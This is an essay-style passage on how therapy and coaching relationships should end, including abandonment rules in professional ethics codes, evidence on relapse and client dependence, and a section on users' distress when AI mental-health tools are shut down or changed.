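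An ending also has to be final enough that the client knows who is responsible for her care. A psychiatrist closing a practice after more than 40 years in a small Midwestern city asked the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee how to handle former clients who might want to meet for coffee. In *Recent Opinions of the APA Ethics Committee*, the committee approved of tapering care before retirement but advised against planned contact afterwards, because it could suggest that treatment is continuing. The committee also reminded the psychiatrist to avoid contact that serves mainly the psychiatrist's own needs.

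### Hard cases

The usual procedure depends on the therapist being able to refer the client to someone. In PsychiatryOnline's *Ending a Treatment Relationship* (2023), Charles Dike, writing as chair of the same committee, recommends giving the client at least three referrals, including a local agency likely to have openings, and contact details for a crisis service. If none of the referrals works out, the client should get back to the psychiatrist, preferably within a month. If the search drags on for months, Dike advises getting a second opinion, and considers it understandable and even advisable to keep treating the client until someone else takes over. Video appointments now widen the choice less, because the waivers that let American psychiatrists treat people in states where they hold no license expired with the COVID-19 emergency.

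The two duties do conflict when no other therapist is available. Suppose the client in the example lives 100 miles from the nearest therapist with an opening. Under CAMFT's Standard 3.8, her therapist should end therapy because it isn't clear that she is benefiting, but under Standard 1.7 the therapist should also help arrange further care, and none is available. A reasonable solution is to change the purpose of the sessions. The therapist could see her once a month, tell her plainly that this is a stopgap, watch for signs that she is getting worse and keep looking for a replacement. Monitoring is a benefit the therapist can honestly promise. The therapist would still need to set a date to review the arrangement, or it could easily last for years.

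A client in crisis has the strongest claim to continued care. Dike criticizes psychiatrists who cut off contact once a client enters a psychiatric hospital and then refuse to take the client back, without arranging adequate follow-up. Griffin advises that a therapist who thinks an ending would put the client at risk may need to continue treatment for the time being, consult a colleague and document the reasons. This works for a crisis that will pass, but some clients are at risk for years, and a therapist who waits for them to be safe may never be able to end therapy. For these clients it is better to arrange a handover so that the new clinician sees the client before the old one leaves.

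When money is the problem, the client may be improving and want to continue. CAMFT's code allows therapists to end therapy over unpaid fees if they do so in a clinically appropriate manner. As an example of abandonment, Barnett and Coffman describe a therapist who ends therapy abruptly when a client can no longer pay. If an insurer refuses to cover more sessions, Griffin suggests helping the client appeal. A therapist who charges $150 a session and offers four free closing sessions bears a real but limited cost of $600.

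Sometimes an employer decides to end therapy. A therapist at a New Jersey nonprofit described such a case in a comment under Barnett and Coffman's article. A client had made great progress over 44 weekly sessions, then changed to an insurer that the agency did not accept. Without telling the therapist, the office manager, who did not know him as a client, phoned to say that he could pay for himself or transfer elsewhere. The therapist learned of this from the client at the start of their next session. The agency did offer him a transfer, so this may not be abandonment in the legal sense. But the therapist, who knew what he needed, had no part in the decision.

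A client may refuse every referral. The *Capps* rule requires an opportunity to find other care, and a client who declines referrals has still had that opportunity. Otherwise, any client could keep a therapist indefinitely by refusing to see anyone else. Dike accepts that clients who pose little or no danger to themselves or others are free to ignore referrals, and says the psychiatrist may then end treatment formally by certified letter. For a client who needs careful follow-up and still refuses, he offers no rule and suggests asking an ethics committee or the psychiatrist's malpractice insurer. Before doing either, a therapist can usefully ask why the client refused, since she may already have tried those clinics or be unable to afford them.

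### Ontario and the client's wish to continue

CRPO, the regulator in Ontario, gives more weight to what the client wants. Under its guidance on discontinuing services, a therapist should keep seeing a client for as long as the client benefits "and/or" wants to continue. Taken literally, the "or" means that a client's wish to stay is enough even without any benefit. But the same guidance lists the therapist's belief that the client will not benefit among the legitimate reasons for stopping. The two statements are consistent if therapy continues by default when the client wants it, and the therapist needs a good reason to end it. On that reading, the woman in the example could stay until her therapist believed that more therapy would not help her, whereas a CAMFT member has to stop as soon as the benefit is unclear.

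CRPO also examines the therapist's reasons, which mattered little in *Sparks*. A therapist may not drop a client out of dislike or because of the client's politics. The therapist must also give the real reason. A therapist who claims to lack the skills for a case but actually finds the client tiresome breaks the standard, even if the referral is excellent. Whether an ending is appropriate depends on these reasons, the client's condition, what other services exist and how much time the client has to arrange them. In Ontario, a therapist in Hicks's position would have had to justify leaving over a relative's threat as well as show that other doctors were available.

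This protects clients well against therapists who leave for their own convenience, but less well against therapy that continues without a clear purpose, because a contented client and a hopeful therapist can keep it going for a very long time.

### Agreed and forced endings

People seem to cope better with endings they have agreed to, though this is hard to establish. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, by Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), cites a qualitative study of how counseling ends. Clients who had agreed to the ending felt more prepared for it and saw it as natural and positive. When the counselor or outside events had ended the relationship, clients reported disappointment and worry.

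A study of this kind can describe how endings felt, but it can't show that a forced ending undid anyone's progress. Clients who agree to stop have often recovered, so they would probably feel better than other clients however therapy ended. Researchers could learn more by following clients whose therapists left because a training placement had finished, since the timing of those endings doesn't depend on how the client is doing. They could compare these clients with others who had improved by the same amount and whose therapy continued.

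Kelly and colleagues also report that fewer clients drop out of fixed-length therapies than out of open-ended ones. Clients who choose a short therapy may differ from other clients, but the finding counts against the worry that people won't commit to help if they know from the start that it will end.

### When an AI system shuts down or changes

An AI coach can disappear because a company fails or a research grant runs out, without anyone considering whether a particular user still needs it. Kelly and colleagues use the term "AI discontinuation effects" for the distress, grief or anxiety that users may feel when an AI mental health tool suddenly ends or gets worse. They distinguish between grief at losing the system, dependency on it for daily coping, and use that resembles an addiction.

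Their framework sorts these events by whether the developer planned the change and whether users heard about it in time to prepare.

| Scenario | Example | What users can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, with notice | A company announces a closing date and winds the service down | Save their records and find other help |
| Planned, without notice | An update changes how the system behaves overnight | Nothing, although the company could have warned them |
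| Unplanned, with notice | A security incident forces a closure after a brief warning | Save the essentials and note a crisis number |
| Unplanned, without notice | The servers go down for good | Nothing |

By the standard of *Capps*, a planned change without notice is the hardest to excuse, because someone knew it was coming and did not tell the users. The boundary between planned and unplanned is less clear than the table suggests. Kelly and colleagues class a grant that expires without notice to users as unplanned, but a grant normally has an end date from the day it is awarded. Companies can often foresee insolvency months ahead. In many closures that surprise users, the provider could have warned them.

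In any of the four scenarios, users may lose access altogether, or the system may keep running with a different personality or way of responding. Kelly and colleagues call the second outcome "zombie AI". To illustrate the distress it can cause, they cite research on Replika, whose users experienced loss and mourning after the company removed certain intimate interactions. This grief is evidence of attachment, but it does not show that the earlier version was good for users. Abandonment law would probably not help them because, under the reasoning in *Dicke*, a provider that still provides a service, however badly, has not withdrawn from it.

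It is also uncertain whether an AI company owes users such a duty at all. The *Capps* rule applies to a doctor whom a patient has engaged to treat an illness, but a company that sells a wellness app may never have agreed to treat anyone. Kelly and colleagues note that responsibility could fall on developers, sponsors, researchers or health care organizations, depending on how people came to use the system. They add that withdrawing the system suddenly may also raise consumer protection issues.

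Whatever the law requires, an AI company can easily give notice. A therapist who gives 90 days' notice has to keep working for 90 days, while a company that already knows its closing date can tell every user with one message. Kelly and colleagues recommend repeated reminders before the closing date, and a closing message that explains the reason and treats distress as a normal response. They also want users to be able to export their conversations, along with a summary of their goals, the skills they practiced and a plan for a crisis. With this summary, a user would not have to start over with the next helper, and Hart's handover letters do the same for her clients.

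Referral is much harder, because people often turn to these systems when they cannot get a therapist, and a list of local therapists may be of little use to them. Kelly and colleagues point out that a closure can hurt people in rural and poor areas most, since they have the fewest alternatives. They propose closing procedures that work without a clinician, with slower tapering and human help for high-risk users where possible. They acknowledge that the framework still needs validation and that its individual measures need rigorous testing.

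They also argue that keeping a system available may be better than even the best-planned ending. In their arrangement, therapist and client decide together that the client will keep using the AI after therapy, and the system alerts the therapist to signs of relapse. This resembles maintenance treatment, and the case for it is much weaker when no clinician is involved and the company alone decides that users should stay.

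Notice can also conflict with safety. If a company discovers that its AI coach encourages some users to harm themselves, giving 60 days' notice before fixing it would prolong the harm. Standard 10.10 requires psychologists to end therapy that is harming a client, and the company should likewise change the system at once. It can still tell users the same day what it changed and why, and direct those who relied on the old version to other help.

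## The view that clients should learn to manage without help

Many therapists hope a client won't need a referral or handover letter to another helper, because they think good help leaves the client able to do what the helper did. A client who has spent months with a therapist working out why he panics on trains should leave able to work out his next fear himself. Judith Beck's textbook *Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (2011) describes the aim as teaching clients to be their own therapists.

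The practical argument for this view is that problems come back, often years later, when the therapist may have moved or retired. A client who has learned a skill can still use it when they do, without paying for it again. Many who hold this view also think that people are better off running their own lives, whatever happens to their symptoms. Research can test the practical argument, but the other claim is a judgment about what makes a good life, and critics dispute it on cultural and philosophical grounds.

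On this view, clients may rely on the therapist during treatment, just as a learner driver relies heavily on the instructor in the first lesson. It would be a problem if, after a hundred lessons, the learner still needed to be told when to brake.

### The counselors' clause on dependent relationships

The 1995 ethics code of the American Counseling Association (ACA) made this view a rule. Under Standard A.1.b, counselors were to encourage clients' growth and "avoid fostering dependent counseling relationships". The same sentence appears under the same number in *Rule 1-Code of Ethics* (2004), which the Arkansas licensing board for addiction counselors adopted. The word "fostering" limited the rule to what the counselor did, so a counselor did not break it just because a client leaned on her heavily after a divorce. A counselor who made every small decision for a client without ever asking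 what the client thought arguably broke the rule.

In 2005, the American Counseling Association replaced the clause with wording that counselors "promote formation of healthy relationships", in the introduction to the section on the counseling relationship. It also removed a sentence against exploiting clients' "trust and dependency" from the standard on dual relationships, meaning contact with a client outside counseling. The association rewrote that standard to allow some outside contact that might benefit the client.

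The new phrase is vaguer than the old one. A "healthy relationship" could be the client's relationship with the counselor or with her husband, and a client can depend heavily on a counselor in a relationship they both find warm. The new phrase also carries less weight, because the old clause was a numbered standard, while the new one is in an introduction, which the 2005 code describes as discussing what counselors "should aspire to". Under the 1995 code, a client who had phoned her counselor before every decision for six years could have complained that the counselor fostered her dependence. Since 2005, such a complaint has had to rest on something else, such as the benefit test.

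The revisers' published accounts do not explain the removal. Glosoff and Kocet (2006), both members of the task force that revised the code, report in *Highlights of the 2005 ACA Code of Ethics* that the ACA's Governing Council had asked for special consideration of cultural and social justice issues. They don't mention the dependence clause, but they say that a full comparison of the two codes was beyond the scope of their article. Glosoff, Miranti and colleagues discussed the main changes in a set of interviews, and none of the ten titles on the ACA's archive page concerns dependence.

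No published account connects the removal with the request about culture, though the two could be related, since some cultures value independence more than others. One later code is slight evidence against a connection. The counselors' code from ASACB (2022) contains the ACA's newer language about exploring one's own cultural identity, followed almost immediately by the old clause on dependent relationships, so whoever combined them evidently saw no conflict. The ACA has not brought the clause back, and its 2026 draft keeps the phrase about healthy relationships.

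### From avoiding dependency to promoting independence

Coaching bodies moved in the opposite direction. The Association for Coaching and the European Mentoring and Coaching Council (EMCC) created a shared code in February 2016, according to the UNM Mentoring Institute's *Five Professional Bodies join in launching an updated Global Code of Ethics* (2018). The first version, *Global Code of Ethics for Coaches & Mentors*, required members to keep the contract to an appropriate length and "actively work to avoid the client's dependency". By the June 2021 version, members had to promote the client's independence and self-reliance. The December 2025 version from EMCC Global keeps that duty and adds a "sense of empowerment" to what members must promote.

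Promoting independence takes more than avoiding dependency. Suppose a manager asks her coach to script every difficult conversation she has with her staff. If he does, he may not intend to make her dependent, and he is giving her what she asked for. But he promotes her self-reliance only when he has her draft a script herself and then comments on it. The 2025 addition is less useful, because a client can feel empowered after every session and still be unable to write the script.

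The duty appears in the part of the code about starting coaching, so a coach should consider how long the work will last before it begins. The right length depends on the goals of the client and of the sponsor, typically an employer who pays for the coaching. An employer has its own reason to want the coaching to finish, but a client who pays for herself has only her own judgment and the coach's to decide when it should end.

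EMCC Global's *The Global Code of Ethics for coaches, mentors and supervisors* (2025) presents itself as guidance that is not legally binding, but the signatory bodies can use it in complaints, and a coach who breaks it can lose accreditation. It sets no maximum number of sessions and does not define self-reliance, so a client would struggle to prove a breach unless it was extreme.

The International Coaching Federation (ICF) bases its rule on the value clients get from coaching. Under Standard 4.3 of its current code, coaches stay alert to a possible "shift in the value received from the coaching relationship" and discuss it with the client. If appropriate, they explore changes or a different coach, professional or resource. The earlier standard, reproduced by ICF (2020), was firmer: a coach who noticed such a shift had to change the relationship or encourage the client to look elsewhere.

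ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics (ICE)* (2025) restores some of that firmness. It makes coaches responsible for setting up a process to review the value of the coaching, and for disengaging when that value is no longer consistent. But it is meant to complement the code, so a coach who ignored it might still meet the standard itself.

Even with the guidance, the ICF's rule has a different effect from the Global Code's. A manager who gets excellent advice from her coach every Monday for ten years is receiving value, so Standard 4.3 gives the coach no reason to suggest ending the coaching. Under the Global Code, he would have to ask why she still can't manage without him.

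### How cognitive behavioral therapists hand over the work

Cognitive behavioral therapy has the most developed techniques for making clients self-sufficient. The therapist explains the method to the client and sets homework so that the client uses it between sessions. Over time, the client takes over setting the agenda for each session. The therapist then spaces the sessions out, helps the client write a plan for relapse, and arranges booster sessions (single follow-up appointments after therapy has ended).

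Suppose a man has three or four panic attacks a week and has stopped taking the train to work. His doctor has ruled out heart disease. He and his therapist agree on twelve sessions.

In the first two sessions, the therapist uses the client's latest attack to teach him how panic works. His heart was pounding after he ran up the station stairs, and he thought he was having a heart attack. The fear made his heart beat faster, which seemed to confirm that he was dying. For homework, he records what he felt, what he feared and what actually happened in every attack. The therapist could treat him without explaining any of this, but then the client would know only that the treatment had worked, and would have nothing to apply to a different fear.

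In session 3 he breathes fast for a minute in her office, which makes him dizzy. Beforehand he is 80% sure he will faint, but he doesn't. He then repeats the exercise alone at home every day. Being alone matters because in the office he could conclude that only a professional's presence kept him safe. Therapists use the term "safety signal" for a person or object that a client credits with preventing a disaster that was never going to happen. His water bottle is one, and his therapist can easily become another, in which case he may have fewer attacks but be more dependent than before.

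He rides one stop with his sister after session 4 and one stop alone after session 5. Then he texts the therapist from the platform to ask whether a tight chest is normal. She could reassure him in ten seconds, and he would probably text again the next morning. In session 6 she asks what his own records show about tight chests. He finds eleven entries and no heart attacks, and they agree that from now on he will check the records before he texts her. (If he had described a new kind of pain, she would have sent him back to his doctor.)

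The therapist sets the agenda for the early sessions. From session 6 she asks the client what they should work on, and by session 8 he arrives with a list. He has also designed his own homework, which is to leave the water bottle at home and take the express train, where he can't get off for 20 minutes.

Until now he and the therapist have met every week. Sessions 9 and 10 are two weeks apart, and sessions 11 and 12 each follow a month's gap. Spacing sessions out like this is called fading, and each gap also tests whether he can cope without her. Before session 10 he catches flu, misses four days of train travel and dreads going back. He starts again by riding one stop, as he did in the spring, and tells the therapist about it afterwards. If he had stayed off the trains until the session, she would have suggested going back to weekly meetings for a while.

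In session 11 he writes a one-page relapse plan. It lists his early warning signs, which are checking his pulse and standing near the doors. It also includes steps for the first week, starting with the records and a one-stop ride. If he is still avoiding trains after two weeks of trying, he will call the therapist.

In session 12 the therapist asks him to plan how he would tackle flying, which they have never discussed. He is slow but produces a sensible plan without her help. This is better evidence of self-sufficiency than the number of attacks that month, because a quiet month can be luck. He also books a booster session, which Beck suggests holding at about three, six and twelve months. At the first one he reports two attacks and describes what he did about them, and the therapist has little to add.

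Some clients leave before there is time for this. Under the ICF's guidance, a coach may offer them a closing session but may not press them to take it. If most of the handover happens in the last few sessions, a client who leaves suddenly will miss it, which is a good reason to teach the method from the start.

### Whether the gains last after therapy ends

If therapy teaches a skill, its benefit should last after therapy ends. Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications in Moderate to Severe Depression* by following 104 adults who had improved during 16 weeks of either cognitive therapy or antidepressant medication. The therapy patients then stopped treatment except for at most three booster sessions over the following year. The researchers randomly assigned the medication patients to keep taking their medication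 or switch to a placebo.

| What happened after the first 16 weeks | Relapsed within a year |
|---|---|
| Stopped cognitive therapy | 30.8% |
| Kept taking medication | 47.2% |
| Switched from medication to a placebo | 76.2% |

In this trial, the clients who stopped therapy after a few months did much better than those who stopped medication. They also did at least as well as those who stayed on medication, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

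The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers assigned people to therapy or medication at random but followed only those who improved. People who improve in therapy may differ from those who improve on a drug, for instance by being better at solving problems to begin with. Each group had only about 35 people. Stopping an antidepressant can also cause symptoms that look like relapse, which would make stopping seem worse than it is.

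Later reviews support the main result. *Does cognitive behaviour therapy have an enduring effect that is superior to keeping patients on continuation pharmacotherapy?* (Cuijpers, Hollon and colleagues, 2013) combined nine trials with 506 clients. The odds of staying well were about 2.6 times as high after stopping therapy as after stopping medication. They were about 1.6 times as high after stopping therapy as when staying on medication, but this difference was not statistically significant. Hollon worked on both the trial and the review, so they are not fully independent.

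Vittengl, Clark and colleagues (2007) had earlier reviewed 28 studies with 1,880 adults in *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression*. Among clients who had improved in cognitive therapy and then stopped, 29% became depressed again within one year and 54% within two. These rates are lower than after medication, but they make it hard to call these clients self-sufficient as a group. Clients who had further sessions after the main treatment relapsed less than those who had only assessments.

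Barlow, Gorman and colleagues (2000) tested therapy and the antidepressant imipramine, alone and combined, in 312 clients with panic disorder (*Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy, Imipramine, or Their Combination for Panic Disorder*). Six months after all treatment had stopped, about 32% of those assigned to therapy alone were doing well, against 20% of those assigned to the drug alone. The figure was 26% for therapy combined with the drug and 41% for therapy combined with a placebo. Perhaps people who took the real drug credited it for their calm, and so lost confidence when they stopped taking it. This would fit the idea of a safety signal, although the trial did not establish the cause.

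### What the trials leave open about dependence

These trials measured relapses and symptoms, not dependence. Self-sufficiency and freedom from symptoms probably go together, but a client can stay well for a year while asking his wife to make every decision, and another can relapse after a bereavement and handle the relapse competently with the skills she learned.

The comparison with medication shows that people do better after stopping therapy than after stopping a drug, but not that therapy designed to make clients independent works better than therapy that isn't. In the review by Vittengl and colleagues, relapse rates after cognitive therapy were similar to those after other therapies designed for depression, some of which put much less weight on homework and formal skills. Perhaps clients learn to cope in those therapies too, but in a different way. Recovery itself may also protect people,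 and the skills may matter less than cognitive therapists think.

Some evidence does suggest that the skills help. Strunk, DeRubeis and colleagues (2007), in *Patients' competence in and performance of cognitive therapy skills*, studied 35 clients who had improved in cognitive therapy. Those who were better at using its techniques on their own relapsed less over the next year. The view predicts this, but the study was small and did not assign skill at random, so the more skilled clients may have had better prospects anyway.

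A direct test would keep the treatment the same and vary only who directs it. Clients in one group would gradually take over setting the agenda and the homework, while in the other group the therapist would stay in charge of both until the last session. Before therapy, at the end and a year later, researchers would measure how well clients handle an unfamiliar problem and how willing they are to try it alone. If the first group did no better, handing over control would be courteous but have little other value.

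### Withdrawing help too early

Critics worry that this view makes neglect look respectable. A clinic with 300 people on its waiting list can end everyone's therapy after six sessions and tell them they now have the tools to help themselves. An insurer can do the same to save money. Both gain when clients leave, and "independence" is a much more attractive reason to give than cost.

The relapse rates strengthen this objection, since many of the people who relapsed must have seemed ready to stop. The view also depends heavily on practice between sessions, which is easier for some clients than others. A woman with two jobs and three children may not complete any homework. Her therapist may take this as a lack of motivation and discharge her for not engaging, when she needed more help in the sessions or exercises short enough to do on the bus.

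Therapists who hold the view can answer that it calls for teaching first and withdrawing afterwards. Six sessions that teach nothing do not make a client independent, however the clinic describes them. In the panic example, the therapist spaced out the sessions only after the client had started to plan his own work, and she was ready to return to weekly sessions if he struggled. A clinic with a fixed limit stops after six sessions whether or not the client has reached that point, and a client who relapses usually has to rejoin the waiting list.

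This answer is convincing if someone correctly judges when the client is ready, but a therapist under pressure to free up appointments will tend to decide that too early. It helps to agree in advance what the client should be able to do before sessions become less frequent, and to check again some months after the last session, though few services do this later check unless someone pays for it.

Some clients need to be able to keep returning to therapy for years. A woman who has had four episodes of depression may do best with maintenance treatment in the form of a session every two months. A therapist who believes in self-sufficiency can offer this and still expect her to set the agenda, review her own warning signs and decide what to practice before the next session.

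## The view that dependence can be part of good treatment

Other therapists worry more about clients who never come to rely on them. For people who have spent their lives trusting nobody, relying on a therapist may be the first step toward relying on a friend. Writers who take this view usually use "dependence" to mean any heavy reliance on the therapist, whether or not it leaves the client less able to cope. They expect the reliance to pass as treatment goes on, but critics suspect that it often continues.

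### Freud on when an analysis is finished

Psychoanalysis is an intensive talking treatment that can take several sessions a week for years. Its founder, Sigmund Freud, asked in *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (1937) whether an analysis ever reaches a natural end. He wrote that in practice it ends when analyst and client stop meeting, which they should do when two conditions are roughly met. First, the client no longer suffers from symptoms and has overcome his anxieties and inhibitions. Second, the analyst judges that the client understands enough of what he had kept out of awareness that the illness is unlikely to return.

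A client can tell whether his symptoms have gone, but Freud left it to the analyst to predict whether they would return, and his own cases show how unreliable that prediction can be. One woman had been unable to walk since puberty because of pains in her legs. Nine months of analysis cured her, and she then coped well with family disasters and money troubles. Twelve or fourteen years later she had a hysterectomy, fell ill again and never recovered. Freud thought she would have stayed well without the operation. If so, the analysis had not ended too early, and nobody could have known how long its effects would last.

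Before the First World War, a rich young Russian came to Freud in Vienna, helpless and accompanied by a private doctor and an attendant. He regained much of his independence in a few years of analysis, and then progress stopped. Freud saw that the man found his position "highly comfortable" and did not want to move closer to the end of treatment. So Freud announced that the coming year would be the last, whatever they achieved in it. Once the man believed this, he made rapid progress, and Freud considered him cured when he left in 1914. But he needed a few more months with Freud around the end of the war, and later several short courses of treatment with one of Freud's pupils.

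The man's reliance on Freud seems to have helped him for a few years and then held him back. Freud called the deadline a "blackmailing device". He thought it worked only if set at the right moment, because an analyst who extends a deadline loses the client's trust. He also warned that some of the client's problems would stay buried. He denied that analysis is endless and called its ending "a practical matter", but he advised analysts to go back into analysis themselves every five years or so.

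### Letting reliance develop

Psychodynamic therapy grew out of psychoanalysis and is usually less intensive. Its practitioners pay close attention to transference, a client's tendency to treat the therapist as she learned to treat important people earlier in life.

Suppose a woman grew up with a mother who was often ill, and learned not to ask for anything. She comes to therapy because her partners complain that they never know what she needs. For two months she is punctual and polite and says she is fine. In the fourth month she starts to dread the therapist's August holiday, and she phones twice in the week before it.

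A therapist who teaches skills might help her plan for the gap, but a psychodynamic therapist would be at least as interested in the phone calls. He asks what she expected when he picked up, and she says she expected him to be annoyed. They talk about where she learned to expect that. The same fear comes up again when she is late with a payment and when she cries in a session, and each time they compare what she feared with what he did. Therapists call this repeated examination "working through". If it succeeds, she learns that she can need someone without driving that person away, and she could hardly have learned this without coming to need her therapist.

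The therapist has to do more than comfort her. When she asks whether she should take a new job, he explores why her opinion seems worthless to her and leaves the decision with her. If he answered, she would feel better that day and ask him again about the next job. The end of therapy also matters, because it brings back her fear of losing people while he is still there to talk about it. Some clients get worse again at this point, which makes it tempting to postpone the ending.

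### Mann's fixed end date

*Time Limited Psychotherapy* (Mann, 1991) describes a psychodynamic treatment that lasts only twelve sessions. In 1962 James Mann was director of psychiatric education at Boston University's medical school, whose outpatient clinic had a long waiting list. He found that many clients had been coming for years, seeing trainees who moved on every six months. The clients discussed much of the same material with each new trainee and did not seem very upset at losing the last one. Mann concluded that they could go on forever with their dependent needs satisfied, although this would not serve their best interests.

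In the treatment Mann designed, the therapist first names a "central issue", a painful belief that the client has held about herself throughout her history. For the woman above, it might be that her needs drive people away. The therapist also sets the date of the last session at the start. Mann thought clients in open-ended therapy live in "child time", in which they expect the therapist to make up for everything eventually. A date makes them face the limits of what therapy can do. The client still becomes attached, often quickly, but she knows a separation is coming, and the therapist helps her get through it with less damage than earlier separations caused. Mann hoped clients would leave with a lasting sense of the therapist as an inner source of support.

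Mann therefore agreed that attachment and loss account for much of therapy's benefit, but not that this has to take years. Earlier analysts were more wary of deadlines. According to *The Termination of Psychoanalysis after Freud*, Freud's colleague Sándor Ferenczi believed that analysis works only if both people can set aside the question of time, though he thought even a short analysis could feel timeless. Some later therapists have come to agree with Mann. *Together We Say Goodbye* describes a therapy that began with no set length and now has a 16-session version, developed partly in response to Mann's work.

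Shefler, Dasberg and Ben-Shakhar (1995), in *A Randomized Controlled Outcome and Follow-Up Study of Mann's Time-Limited Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 33 people to start Mann's treatment at once or wait three months. Those who started at once improved by about one standard deviation more than those who waited, a large effect. The gains held six and twelve months after therapy ended, so a client can evidently become attached to a therapist, stop seeing him on a set date and stay better. But the researchers compared the treatment only with waiting, so the trial doesn't show that the fixed date helped or that 40 sessions would have helped less.

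Mann also chose clients who he thought could get involved and let go quickly, judging by how they had handled earlier losses. These people are probably the least likely to become stuck in therapy. But he reported, from clinical experience, that clients who had become dependent through too much treatment with too many therapists could do very well with a deadline.

### The secure base

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, gave another reason to accept reliance. A small child at a playground climbs higher when her father is sitting on the bench, but if he keeps wandering off, she spends her time watching him. Bowlby thought adults are much the same. Glanert, Sürig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, quote his description of an adult who goes out to explore from a "secure personal base" and returns from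 time to time. If he was right, a reliable therapist makes it easier for clients to try difficult things, and one who pulls back early to teach independence may make them cling more.

Supporters often add that clients do better when they have a good alliance with the therapist, meaning a warm bond and agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them. Extensive evidence supports this, including *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), which combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 clients. But a client can have an excellent alliance with a therapist she hardly depends on, so this research supports dependence only if dependence improves the alliance.

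In *The dependency paradox in close relationships*, Brooke Feeney (2007) tested Bowlby's idea on couples. She expected people to become more self-sufficient when their partners accepted their dependence, for instance by responding sensitively to signs of distress. In two studies, she asked couples about this and watched them interact in a laboratory. She also gave people a task to do alone and varied the help they got from their partners, and she followed couples for six months to see how independently they pursued their goals. She consistently found that people whose partners accepted their dependence were less dependent and acted more independently.

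Popular accounts tend to overstate this finding. *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post, presents the research as showing that people who depend more on their partners experience more independence. Feeney studied how partners respond when someone needs help, and people with responsive partners may well ask for less of it. Later work from her group also suggests that accepting dependence isn't enough. Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Social support is a balancing act*, found that people became less anxious about their relationships when their partners supported both their dependence and their independence.

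The couples research also has a weakness, because Feeney could vary the help people got during a task but could not assign them accepting partners. Independent people may bring out acceptance in their partners, since it is easier to be patient with someone who rarely needs help.

The findings apply only partly to therapy. They make it less likely that responding to a distressed client will by itself make her helpless, and they suggest that a therapist should answer the August phone calls kindly. They offer very little evidence about endings. A partner normally remains available, and this continuing availability may be what makes people bold. A therapist is available for an hour a week, for a fee, and is supposed to end the relationship. Therapists need to know whether the boldness lasts under those conditions, which cannot be learned from research on couples who stay together.

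### What happens to dependent clients

Studies of therapy clients provide more direct evidence. In a survey of 742 Dutch outpatients, Geurtzen and colleagues found that more dependent clients had a better alliance with their therapists, the opposite of what they had expected. Dependency scores correlated at about 0.3 with each part of the alliance. More dependent clients also had somewhat more severe symptoms (a correlation of 0.21) and less hope and confidence. This could mean that dependence makes people worse, or that people who feel worse depend more on a therapist they like.

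By contrast, passive clients, such as those who left all the initiative to the therapist, had a worse alliance and clearly more symptoms (0.37). The researchers decided that passivity was a separate problem and left it out of their final questionnaire. A client who phones too often but arrives with her own ideas is apparently in a better position than one who waits for the therapist to fix things. *Care dependency may help and hurt psychological treatment* (2019) reports a similar split among 136 students treated by fellow trainees. Students who wanted more contact had a better alliance, while those who submitted to the therapist or saw no alternative to the treatment were more passive.

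Two studies used the same questionnaire to follow clients over time. In *"I Need You!" Patients' Care Dependency Patterns During Psychotherapy for Personality Disorders*, Geurtzen, Karremans and colleagues (2023) studied 113 people during nine months of group therapy, which most attended four or five days a week. Glanert and colleagues studied 100 people, nearly all with depression, during eight weeks at a German day clinic.

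| Kind of dependence | Nine months, personality disorders | Eight weeks, depression |
|---|---|---|
| Need for contact with the therapist | Rose, with no link to improvement | Fell, with no clear link to depression |
| Belief that nothing else could help | Fell, and people improved more when it fell further | Fell, but higher scores went with worse depression |
| Submission to the therapist's judgment | No clear change and no link to improvement | Fell, with no clear link to depression |

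In the nine-month study, average need for contact rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while the belief that nothing else could help fell from 4.6 to 3.6. People were growing fonder of their therapists while seeing more ways to manage without them, as supporters of the view would predict. This also counts against the researchers' earlier suggestion that clients with a good therapist start to undervalue friends and family.

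The evidence is thin, though. Only 35 people completed every assessment in the nine-month study, and the researchers left out 20 who quit early. The program also had a fixed end, so the results may not apply to open-ended therapy. In the day clinic, each one-point increase in the belief that nothing else could help was associated with a depression score less than half a point higher on a 27-point scale. In both studies, people may have seen more alternatives because they were already feeling better.

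In the nine-month study, people who agreed that they were dependent on their treatment tended to want to continue it, even after the researchers allowed for how ill they were (a correlation of 0.42). This should worry supporters, because dependence may keep some clients in therapy for reasons other than their symptoms.

### Whether self-reliance is the right aim

Some critics question the goal of self-reliance itself. Philosophers usually define autonomy as governing one's own life. Defenders of relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited a book of that name in 2000, argue that this doesn't require deciding everything alone. In their view, people acquire the ability to make their own decisions through relationships, and can lose it through them too. A child learns what she wants partly because someone asks her and takes the answer seriously. A woman whose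 husband mocks every plan she makes may stop making plans, even though nobody has forbidden her anything.

On this account, a client who talks over every big decision with her therapist may be more autonomous than one who decides alone because she is afraid to ask. But the account doesn't excuse all reliance. A relationship can weaken a person's judgment as well as strengthen it, and a kind therapist who always seems to know best could weaken it without meaning to. A relational philosopher would still have to ask whether the client's judgment is getting stronger.

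Other critics say that self-reliance is a Western ideal that therapists present as mental health. The PACT Institute's *Interdependence*, written for couples therapists, criticizes Western society for treating independence as a virtue and dependence as immature or weak. The Japanese psychiatrist Takeo Doi thought that *amae*, the wish to rely on another person's indulgence, was central to Japanese relationships, and he found no good word for it in Western languages. A therapist who urges a 30-year-old to move out of his parents' house may be teaching him a cultural norm. Even within American psychology, Bornstein and Languirand argue in *Healthy Dependency* that too little dependency is as bad as too much.

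This is a fair criticism of any therapist who wants clients to need nobody, but it does little to defend long reliance on a therapist. People who value interdependence generally mean relying on relatives, friends and neighbors, who can also rely on them. A client from a community with that value has more reason than most to object if her therapist takes her sister's place. The criticism is also compatible with self-sufficiency in the narrower sense of managing without a particular helper, which a client has achieved if she now takes her troubles to her sister instead of her therapist.

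### Treatment with no planned end

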